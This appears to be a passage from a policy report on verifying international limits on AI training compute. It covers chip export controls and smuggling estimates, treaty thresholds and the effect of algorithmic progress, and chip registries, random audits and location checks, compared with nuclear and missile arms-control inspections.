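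The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, whoever will use them. Recipients with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates need licences too, except for transactions among entities that Washington has approved in advance. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, including with import restrictions.

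### Megaspeed and the scale of smuggling

The rule came out days after new reports about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, writes that the reports allege Megaspeed passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections. The company also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, so investigators have to distinguish chips that left the region from chips that stayed and served Chinese customers.

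The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. ETV Bharat reports that in June 2025 Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected its premises and interviewed its chief executive. Yet a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight more months, according to a New York Times investigation cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department gave it permission. In Indonesia, officials who raided another subsidiary found empty server racks, which suggests the chips were never installed there.

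The US Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation, but no one has yet proved that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Singapore's police investigated suspected false declarations about servers and gave the former chief executive a warning, but found too little evidence to charge her, according to NDTV Profit's *'Probe Began In 2024'*. After two years of investigation, several governments still have not established where the chips went, even though the company was a known customer of a single supplier. This suggests that controls work poorly when they rely on paperwork at the point of sale.

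Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 working paper for the Washington think tank CNAS that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock that sellers reported implied about 100,000 H100s, but Grunewald and Fist call these figures patchy and probably unreliable. They combined the figures with other public evidence in a probabilistic model to reach their estimate.

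Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers the period through 2025 and measures computing power instead of counting chips. Indictments and press investigations pointed to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI puts the real total between 290,000 and 1.6 million with 90% confidence. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The traced chips equal roughly a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies that those lawful sources supplied about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The smuggled share of China's total could therefore be anywhere from about a fifth to more than half.

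Customs records provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it could also have innocent causes, because an importing country may record where goods were made while the exporting country records where they went next. In September 2026, C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit networks, combined Chinese government records with trade and company data and identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. In one, universities and research institutes acquire the chips directly.

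These estimates overlap, so adding them together would double-count some chips. They all indicate substantial smuggling, and even Epoch AI's lowest figure is too large to dismiss. But 660,000 H100-equivalents is only about 4% of the more than 15 million that Epoch AI estimated worldwide in January 2026, and China would surely have bought far more on an open market. Denial has slowed China considerably, but it would not keep a determined state below a fixed limit if smuggling continued at this rate.

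### Models that leave without the chips

The November rule does less about copied models. It removes the export control on model weights that the Biden administration introduced in January 2025, which the US government never enforced. Holland & Knight notes that BIS does count a data centre towards the threshold if one of its customers uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. That may deter a business that openly sells such a service, but it has no effect on a thief who takes the weights, or on a company that questions an American model through thousands of fake accounts and trains its own model on the answers.

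Developers themselves have to guard the weights and watch for customers who appear to be harvesting answers. An agreement between states could require good security. It could also make each government responsible for prosecuting theft by its own companies, which export controls cannot do.

### Objections from the countries on the list

China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised to protect the country's interests, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. Southeast Asian governments were more careful. Thailand said it was ready to examine data centres more closely, Indonesia asked its companies how the rule would affect investment, and Malaysia's trade minister told data centre operators to comply. Malaysia has attracted 385.7 billion ringgit of data centre investment since 2021, and shares in two of its data centre contractors fell nearly a fifth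 the day after the announcement.

Singapore objects that the figures make it look worse than it is. It accounted for 22% of Nvidia's reported revenue, but only 1% of the chips were in use there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go directly to other countries. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but would help American officials check how companies there use their chips. He was more worried about local companies that need chips. These companies now need licences that their American competitors in Singapore do not, and Hendrichs expects new projects with Chinese links to face months of delay.

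In Brazil, the complaint is that the country is on the list at all. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't explain why, and suggests that the reason may be a TikTok-linked data centre under construction at the port of Pecém. Antonelli (2026), in *Entre Washington e Pequim*, accepts that the American security concern is serious but argues that Brazil's freedom to decide on its own infrastructure now depends on a foreign power.

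None of the five governments has refused to cooperate, as the Netherlands did when Washington tried to dictate ASML's sales. The five depend on imported chips, so their cooperation may last only until Huawei or another supplier can offer an alternative.

Washington has also weakened its case for asking other states to be strict. In January 2026 it began reviewing licences for certain chip sales to China itself case by case instead of presuming refusal, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The November rule appeared as Trump left for his meeting with Xi, and The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that he often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings. A government that tightens its export controls to please Washington can't be sure that Washington won't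 trade the restrictions away.

BIS will consider how well a country enforces export controls when it reviews each licence, according to National Law Review (2026). That gives the five governments a reason to improve enforcement, but American officials still decide on each shipment. The Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-members that met its limits was a better offer, because a state knew what was required and a meeting of all the members judged whether it had complied. A chip agreement could work the same way and lift the licence requirement for any country that its members found had met its terms.

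## Setting the limit and keeping it meaningful

A limit on AI training needs a number that stands in for how dangerous the finished model will be, which nobody can measure in advance. Arms control treaties also relied on numbers that matched the danger only roughly. Most proposals for AI use the total compute in a training run, but developers need less compute every year to get the same result.

### What the treaties measured

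In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground at yields above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Scher and colleagues at MIRI say the aim was to hinder the development of larger warheads. Although the limit was easy to define, yields were hard to measure from another country. Seismologists estimated them from the size of the tremor, and the rock under the main Soviet test site carried tremors better than the rock in Nevada, so American estimates of Soviet tests tended to be too high. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after each side had measured an explosion at the other's test site. Designers could also evade the limit by testing a large warhead at reduced yield and calculating how it would perform at full yield.

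Missile treaties counted launchers, and later warheads too. The 1991 START treaty allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Where negotiators could not count warheads directly, they agreed on a counting rule. New START, for example, counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry many more.

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics consider the figures too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium. But the figures have kept most of their meaning over decades of use because physics determines how much plutonium will sustain a chain reaction, while nothing comparable determines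 how much compute a dangerous model needs.

### The proposed thresholds

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the limits in four proposals. The MIRI draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the strictest. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) would set the limit on training runs ten times higher than the MIRI draft does. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would set it a thousand times higher, but would also cap computing speed.

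| Proposal | Training ban above | Oversight from | Limits on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of older models | 10²² FLOP | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only at declared, monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None specified | None specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Regulation from 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, ban above 10¹⁹ |
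| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Regulation from 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, ban above 10²⁰ |

Scher and colleagues give the fullest reasons for their limits. Nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model, and they think a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. They therefore set the ban slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the best in 2025, which leaves some margin for better algorithms. Models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far seemed harmless, and hobbyists would be unlikely to exceed that amount by accident. The limit of 16 chips is a compromise. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, and a lower limit would be even harder to enforce.

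The team calls these numbers guesses. A note in an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, says that 16 chips is twice the number that the accompanying book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls clearly safe.

The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold has a precedent in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that poses systemic risks. It is about half of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The two proposals at 10²⁷ have ambitious aims despite their high limit. *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, and Aguirre wants to stop short of autonomous systems as generally capable as people. No known model had used 10²⁷ FLOP when the proposals appeared in 2025, so governments could have adopted the cap without outlawing any existing model.

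That may no longer be true. Epoch AI's largest estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. Vladimir Nesov's LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* suggests about 1.3 × 10²⁷ for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to a comment on another LessWrong post, *My picture of the present in AI*, 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed would perform about that many operations. These are outsiders' inferences from the hardware Anthropic probably had, and they could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Still, the most permissive cap in the table is now close to the compute used to train the leading models, while the strictest is several hundred times lower than the estimate for Grok 4.

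START and the Washington Naval Treaty also set limits below what the parties already had, as Scher and colleagues point out. But the parties to those treaties could dismantle missiles and scrap ships. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and nobody can recall the ones whose weights are public. The MIRI draft therefore lets people keep using old models and limits only how much further they may train them.

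### How long a forbidden run takes

A limit in FLOP is easier to judge when converted into chips and days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, but real training runs don't reach that speed, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is a reasonable figure for useful work. At that rate, ten thousand H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and reach 10²⁴ operations in 250,000 seconds, or about three days.

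| Chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000,000 H100s | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

The top row shows why the MIRI draft pairs a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP with a hardware limit of 16 chips. Someone who stayed under the hardware limit would need years to break the training limit. Scher and colleagues calculate two years instead of five because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, and chips that are busy half the time. The difference shows how much the protection depends on assumptions about efficiency.

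The speed caps in the other two proposals have a similar purpose. A cluster running at *A Narrow Path*'s limit of 10¹⁹ operations per second would take a little over three years to perform 10²⁷ operations. At Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰, it would take less than four months.

The largest data centres are already close to the size in the bottom row, and they are growing. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. Each run takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the site could pass 10²⁷ FLOP in about a week.

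Developers would not normally start an eight-year run, because a rival who waited for better chips and algorithms would overtake them. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* uses this kind of reasoning to estimate how long a run can usefully last. An agreement that stopped chips and algorithms from improving would remove much of the reason to wait, so a cheater might find a very long run on a few chips more attractive than a company does today.

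### How fast better algorithms weaken a limit

Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues take from a 2024 study. A model that requires 10²⁷ FLOP now would require only 1.2 × 10²⁵ after four years. Ten thousand H100s, which would need eight years for the original run, could then produce an equally capable model in five weeks. A cap still set at 10²⁷ FLOP would permit models far more capable than those it was meant to stop.

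Nobody knows the true rate. Recent estimates range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10²⁷ to become 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Hans Gundlach, data and model size held fixed | 1.6-fold | 10 years |
| 2024 study used in the MIRI draft | 3-fold | 4 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2½ years |
| Anson Ho at Epoch AI, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 years |
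| MIRI essay on catching up | 60-fold | 13 months |

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, show where the uncertainty comes from. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F, by the formula C = k ln F + b, where k is how much the score gains from extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To isolate k, they averaged it across three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained at several sizes with one recipe, and got 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But k differed between the families, and the most recent family alone implies a twentyfold fall each year. The full range of estimates runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall.

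By the same study's figures, a fixed cap on compute that nobody broke would have slowed progress by a little under half. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With compute held constant, better algorithms and data would still have added about 0.3 points a year.

The estimates also differ because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* leaves out gains from better data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute anyone has used to match a given capability, so it includes what followers learn from leaders. A commenter on the essay's forum version argued that sixtyfold is too high and threefold too low for this purpose. Ho's tenfold figure, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is a personal best guess with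 an 80% range of 2 to 50. The catch-up rate matters to negotiators who want to stop outsiders from copying existing models, while the slower rates are probably more relevant to keeping anyone from going beyond those models.

A low limit might last longer than a high one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed individual innovations from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest seems to come from two changes that help more as training runs grow, mainly the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. If so, developers confined to small runs would lose much of the benefit of new algorithms.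 But the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusions about large models depend on extending the trend by five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also points out that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and suspects that better data is the reason.

Average rates of progress also hide sudden jumps. According to the 2024 study, the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed sevenfold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that could make a limit obsolete before the member states had met to discuss it.

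### Ways to get more from the same training run

Developers can also improve a model after its initial training. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. That comparison covers only the final run, and OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 in total once experiments are included. A limit on individual runs would not cover those experiments if each fell below it. More compute also does not reliably produce a more capable model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals.

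The MIRI draft sets a separate, lower limit for post-training. But no training limit covers the compute a model uses when it runs, and reasoning models use that compute to produce better answers. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the gain from reasoning models on some benchmarks was as large as the gain from the Transformer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running models at a given level of performance about threefold a year, not counting any savings on hardware. A state with a fixed stock of chips could therefore get more work out of its existing models each year without training anything. Caps on computing speed would limit this somewhat.

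Distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", reduces training compute. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities using 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, copying a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would take 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although DistilBERT was tiny by today's standards and the saving may not carry over to larger models. If training above 10²⁴ FLOP were banned, many models above the limit could still serve as teachers, including some that anyone can download. Negotiators could count the teacher's training compute towards the student's total, but inspectors would then have to establish where the student's training data came from.

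Finally, a developer can spread one run over many distant sites. For example, 63 groups of 16 H100s, each small enough to escape the MIRI draft's reporting rule, would total about 1,000 chips and cost about $32 million at 2025 prices. Together they would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, or in two months if slow connections wasted half their time. This would violate the draft, which treats chips working together on a task as one cluster wherever they are, but it might go unnoticed because small sites are the hardest to find.

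Distance makes such a run difficult because the chips have to keep exchanging results, but newer methods let each site work alone for longer between exchanges. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used these methods to train a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, with computers on three continents. By the 6 × N × D rule, that run took 6 × 10²² FLOP, well above the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold and about a sixteenth of the amount it would ban. Scher and colleagues would also limit the total memory of an unmonitored group of chips, which makes it harder to fit a large model into each group, and ban research on distributed training.

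### Lowering the limit

The obvious response to better algorithms is to lower the threshold. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, with a conference to review the limit at least once a year. The draft treaty also included the expectation that dangerous AI would need less compute over time. That reasoning implies a falling limit, yet two years later *A Narrow Path*, of which Miotti is the lead author, put it at 10²⁷. The limit probably rose because frontier models had come to use more compute, which made it harder to win support for a ban far below their level. Governments that wait would be tempted to set a higher limit for the same reason.

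Few arms control limits tighten on a schedule set by science, but the Montreal Protocol comes close. Its members can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone, without ratifying a new treaty, and they have done so repeatedly. Members accepted this largely because industry kept finding substitutes. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the United States and China can each veto approval, so either could keep a limit from falling.

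Each reduction also brings more people under the rules. If the compute required falls threefold each year, work that takes 16 H100s today would take one after two and a half years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible. Scher and Thiergart add that AI could speed up the trend by automating the research behind it. Over the 20 years that *A Narrow Path* aims to gain, a threefold yearly fall would turn 10²⁷ FLOP into about 3 × 10¹⁷, which one H100 performs in 12 minutes. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but a compute limit clearly can't provide decades of safety unless something also slows the research.

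### Testing models directly

Limiting what models can do would avoid the need to keep lowering the threshold. Scher and colleagues would prefer such a limit, but they point out that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Testing the model afterwards is too late to prevent its creation, and someone may already have stolen the weights. A single model with dangerous abilities could do lasting damage to the purpose of an AI agreement, whereas a nuclear test slightly above 150 kilotons did no such damage to the test treaty.

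Test results are also easier to dispute than FLOP counts. They vary with the prompts, tools and computing time the tester allows, and developers can train a model to do well on a known test, or badly if a high score would bring a ban. Even the broad trend is hard to read. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to check whether their combined score could detect a sudden doubling in the speed of progress. It usually detected the change within two or three months, but it gave a false alarm in 38% of cases where nothing had changed.

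Testing works better as a way to adjust a compute limit than as a replacement for one. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would evaluate models trained between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. If these models became more capable from year to year, that would be evidence that algorithms had improved despite the rules and that the threshold should fall. Members could then base the decision on models they had examined instead of choosing between a threefold and a sixtyfold estimate.

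### Restricting research

The MIRI draft goes further and is meant to stop the improvement itself. It would restrict work on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on distributed training, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would still be allowed. Monitored training runs could use only techniques on an approved list. To check compliance, the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research.

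They call such restrictions "normally a bad idea", and the drawbacks would be considerable. Cheaper training also uses less electricity and widens access, and it would often be hard to tell a better diagnostic tool from a better general method. Governments would also gain the power to punish people for publishing mathematics.

The precedents for restricting knowledge and research are mixed. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb. The United States also controlled the export of encryption as a munition until 1996, but the methods spread anyway. Biologists agreed in 1975 to forgo some experiments with recombinant DNA, but they had asked for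 the rules themselves. Nuclear secrecy also had the advantage of starting when a few government laboratories did most of the work, whereas companies and universities around the world already know how to train large models.

How much a research ban would add to a compute cap depends on where the gains come from. If most of them appear only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, the cap alone would hold back much of the progress, and a narrow ban might be enough. If they come mainly from better data, the ban would have to cover choosing and cleaning data, which is much harder to separate from ordinary business.

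The plan to watch a limited number of experts is also becoming outdated. Scher and colleagues assumed in 2025 that existing models could not contribute much to AI research just by running. Epoch AI has since found signs that models are speeding up AI research at OpenAI. On about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier, contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged changes that would normally take very high effort. As models take over more of the research, inspectors will learn less about it from interviewing scientists and will have to find out what the models are working on.

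## Counting declared chips and finding undeclared ones

Every limit on compute depends on knowing how many AI chips a country has and where they are. In arms control, each government usually declares its stock and inspectors check the declaration. A declaration can be incorrect, because it lists chips that are somewhere else, or incomplete, because it leaves out chips or whole sites. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the listed sites, but to test completeness they have to look for sites that aren't listed. Nuclear inspectors hardly tried to do that until a government had deceived them.

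### Checking nuclear material against the accounts

An NPT member without nuclear weapons must report nearly every facility that holds nuclear material. The operators keep accounts of the material that arrives, leaves and remains, and IAEA inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. Baker describes much of this work as simple. Inspectors count containers, tip cans to test their weight and take radiation readings. They make quick, rough measurements of many containers to detect whether a state has removed a lot of material from a few, and precise measurements of a random sample to detect whether it has removed a little from many. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion.

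Inspectors usually return every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could make a weapon from the material. In between, they rely on seals and cameras. If a container's seal is intact and the video shows that nobody has opened it, they don't have to measure the contents again. At some plants, operators must report each delivery and hold it for a fixed period so that an inspector arriving at short notice can still check it. Inspectors also compare buildings with their declared floor plans, during construction and afterwards, to find hidden rooms. The IAEA spent about $150 million on all its verification in 2022, roughly 2% of the capital cost of the data centre in Inner Mongolia described earlier.

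Declarations are useful even when governments lie in them. If a government must report what it keeps at each site, it has to tell a detailed lie to hide something, and a single visit or document may expose that lie. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers gave the purpose as acid filtration. The IAEA cited the discrepancy in its report concluding that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

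### Missile data and factory gates

Under START, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other how many missiles and bombers they had, of what types and where, and kept the information up to date. Each then sent inspectors to the other's declared sites, with annual quotas that ranged from 10 to 28 visits in START and its related treaties. Inspectors counted and measured, and under New START they counted the warheads on an opened missile through a soft cover that hid their design. Both countries relied on satellites and spies, not inspectors, to search for secret bases.

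The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty) added permanent monitoring at factory gates. Thirty American monitors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and a Soviet team lived beside a plant in Utah. The monitors stayed outside the factories and watched the perimeter. They looked at, measured and, if necessary, X-rayed anything leaving that was large enough to be a banned missile. New START dropped this practice, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

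Gate monitoring could be more valuable for chips than for missiles, since so few factories make chips. But a delivery van can carry hundreds of chips, whereas a missile needs a railway wagon, so monitors would have to count the chips in each box. They would also need a record from inside the factory to compare with that count.

### A registry of every chip

The nearest equivalent of nuclear accounts is a registry of chips and their owners, like the one Belfield proposes for the Secure Chips Agreement. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how an international consortium could build one. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training. The consortium would monitor key machines in those factories, for example by continuous video. It would then follow the silicon wafers to the plants that cut and package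 them, and keep a chain of custody until each chip reached its final owner. Owners would have to report any sale, loss or damage.

Baker sketches a similar system with several overlapping checks. Instruments on the machines would measure output, and auditors would look for purchases of materials that the declared output could not explain. Data centres would have to keep new chips for a minimum period, so an operator could not always claim a missing chip had just left. Inspectors would also watch the destruction of old chips. Memory purchases provide another check, because each type of AI chip needs a known amount of high-bandwidth memory. A factory that bought enough memory for a million chips and declared 800,000 would have to account for the rest.

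Seals would work well for chips in storage but less well for chips in use, because technicians need access to those for repairs. Scher and colleagues propose gathering chips into monitored centres to reduce the work of checking them. Governments could buy the chips or let the owners keep control of them after the move.

A chip registry would have to start with a census, because millions of chips were in use before any registry existed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests building the census from chipmakers' records. It also suggests requiring owners to register even fairly small holdings, since registration is little burden and would make closer oversight easier later.

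The opening declaration also gives a government its best chance to leave something out. When North Korea first let IAEA inspectors in, they found that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. Plutonium carries physical traces of its history, but a census of chips would depend on records. TSMC's records would cover most American-designed chips. Records of chips made in China would come mainly from Chinese manufacturers, and smuggled chips would appear in the sellers' records under the wrong owner.

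### What a random check can prove

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that inspectors could probably rely on random audits instead of examining every chip, because a frontier training run needs so many chips that diverting that many would be hard to miss. A short calculation shows when this is true.

Suppose that an operator has declared 100,000 chips and that 1,000 of them, or 1%, are missing. An inspector picks one serial number at random and asks to see the chip. The chance that it is there is 0.99. The chance that 300 randomly chosen chips are all there is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 0.049. The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one absence after checking only 0.3% of the stock. More generally, if a fraction f is missing, the number of checks needed to find an absence with probability p is about

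n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f).

The number of checks rises steeply as the diversion gets smaller.

| Chips missing out of 100,000 | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one absence |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 30 |
| 1,000 | About 300 |
| 100 | About 3,000 |
| 16 | About 17,000 |

The number of checks needed depends much more on the share of chips missing than on the size of the stock. If 10,000 chips were missing from a worldwide registry of 20 million, about 6,000 checks would be enough to detect the loss. But random checks are a poor way to enforce a very low limit. Just under 1,000 chips could still be missing after 300 checks found nothing wrong, and that many could break the MIRI draft's training limit in about a month. The draft lets people keep clusters of 16 chips unmonitored, and detecting a loss that small would require checking a sixth of the stock.

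A missing chip does not prove cheating either, because honest operators replace chips that break. A study of more than 1,000 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that technicians replaced about 0.45% of them a year. If an honest operator had not updated its records for a year, a check of 300 chips would find at least one missing about 74% of the time. Operators would therefore have to report replacements quickly and keep the broken chips for inspectors to see.

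Inspections would not require a large staff. Shavit estimates that in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, it would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 inspectors, compared with 280 at the IAEA in 2021. The inspectors would also read a log of each chip's training work, which today's chips do not keep in the form Shavit's proposal requires.

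### Replica servers and location checks

The calculation assumes the inspector can recognise the right chip. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, an American server manufacturer, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, inspectors saw non-working replicas carrying the labels and serial numbers of servers that had already left, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) concludes that inspectors should check the identity of the people they meet, look for tampered labels and make sure the equipment runs. A stronger test is to verify a working chip's identity using a secret cryptographic key stored inside it.

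Avellar and Grunewald write about American export controls but suggest that an international agreement could use the same methods. In one method, the US government would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. The deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Data centres already swap out broken chips, so the disruption would be small. Embassies would need secure storage and trained staff. In an agreement between rival states, the parties would want a neutral collection point instead.

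Another method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds can't be more than 400 kilometres from the server. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The method does not cover chips in transit or in a warehouse, and owners could manipulate the timings or compromise the servers. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use it as a first warning, followed by a video check or a visit.

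Congress may soon require something similar. Eastland reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act, which would require chip tracking, to the annual defence bill alongside the MATCH Act. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

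The Commerce Department would choose among several methods, including location signals and on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. An operator who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. The bill also covers only chips sent abroad, so Washington would learn where those chips are, but Beijing would learn nothing about the much larger stock inside the United States.

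### How Iraq deceived the inspectors

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb in buildings next to those sites. The inspectors had little practical power to look inside, because their agreement with Iraq dealt with material the government had declared. The world learned how far the programme had gone only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers.

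Baker collects several explanations for this gap in the original system. Negotiators around 1970 thought intelligence agencies would find secret facilities and report them, and that most states could not build a complete nuclear industry alone. They also thought governments would never accept inspectors who could go anywhere, and the IAEA had no good way to search. Some of these assumptions were reasonable at the time, but nobody revised the system when they stopped being true.

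The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose template dates from 1997. A state that accepts it must also declare places that may hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops and certain research laboratories. Inspectors can visit these with 24 hours' notice, and other buildings at a nuclear site with as little as two hours' notice. They can also ask to sample for nuclear particles almost anywhere in the country. If the state can't grant access to a location, it must try to satisfy the inspectors another way.

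These powers have limits. The protocol is voluntary, and many states had not adopted it when Baker wrote in 2023. Searching for secret activity is also slow. For 2021, the IAEA said it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements had undeclared material or activities.

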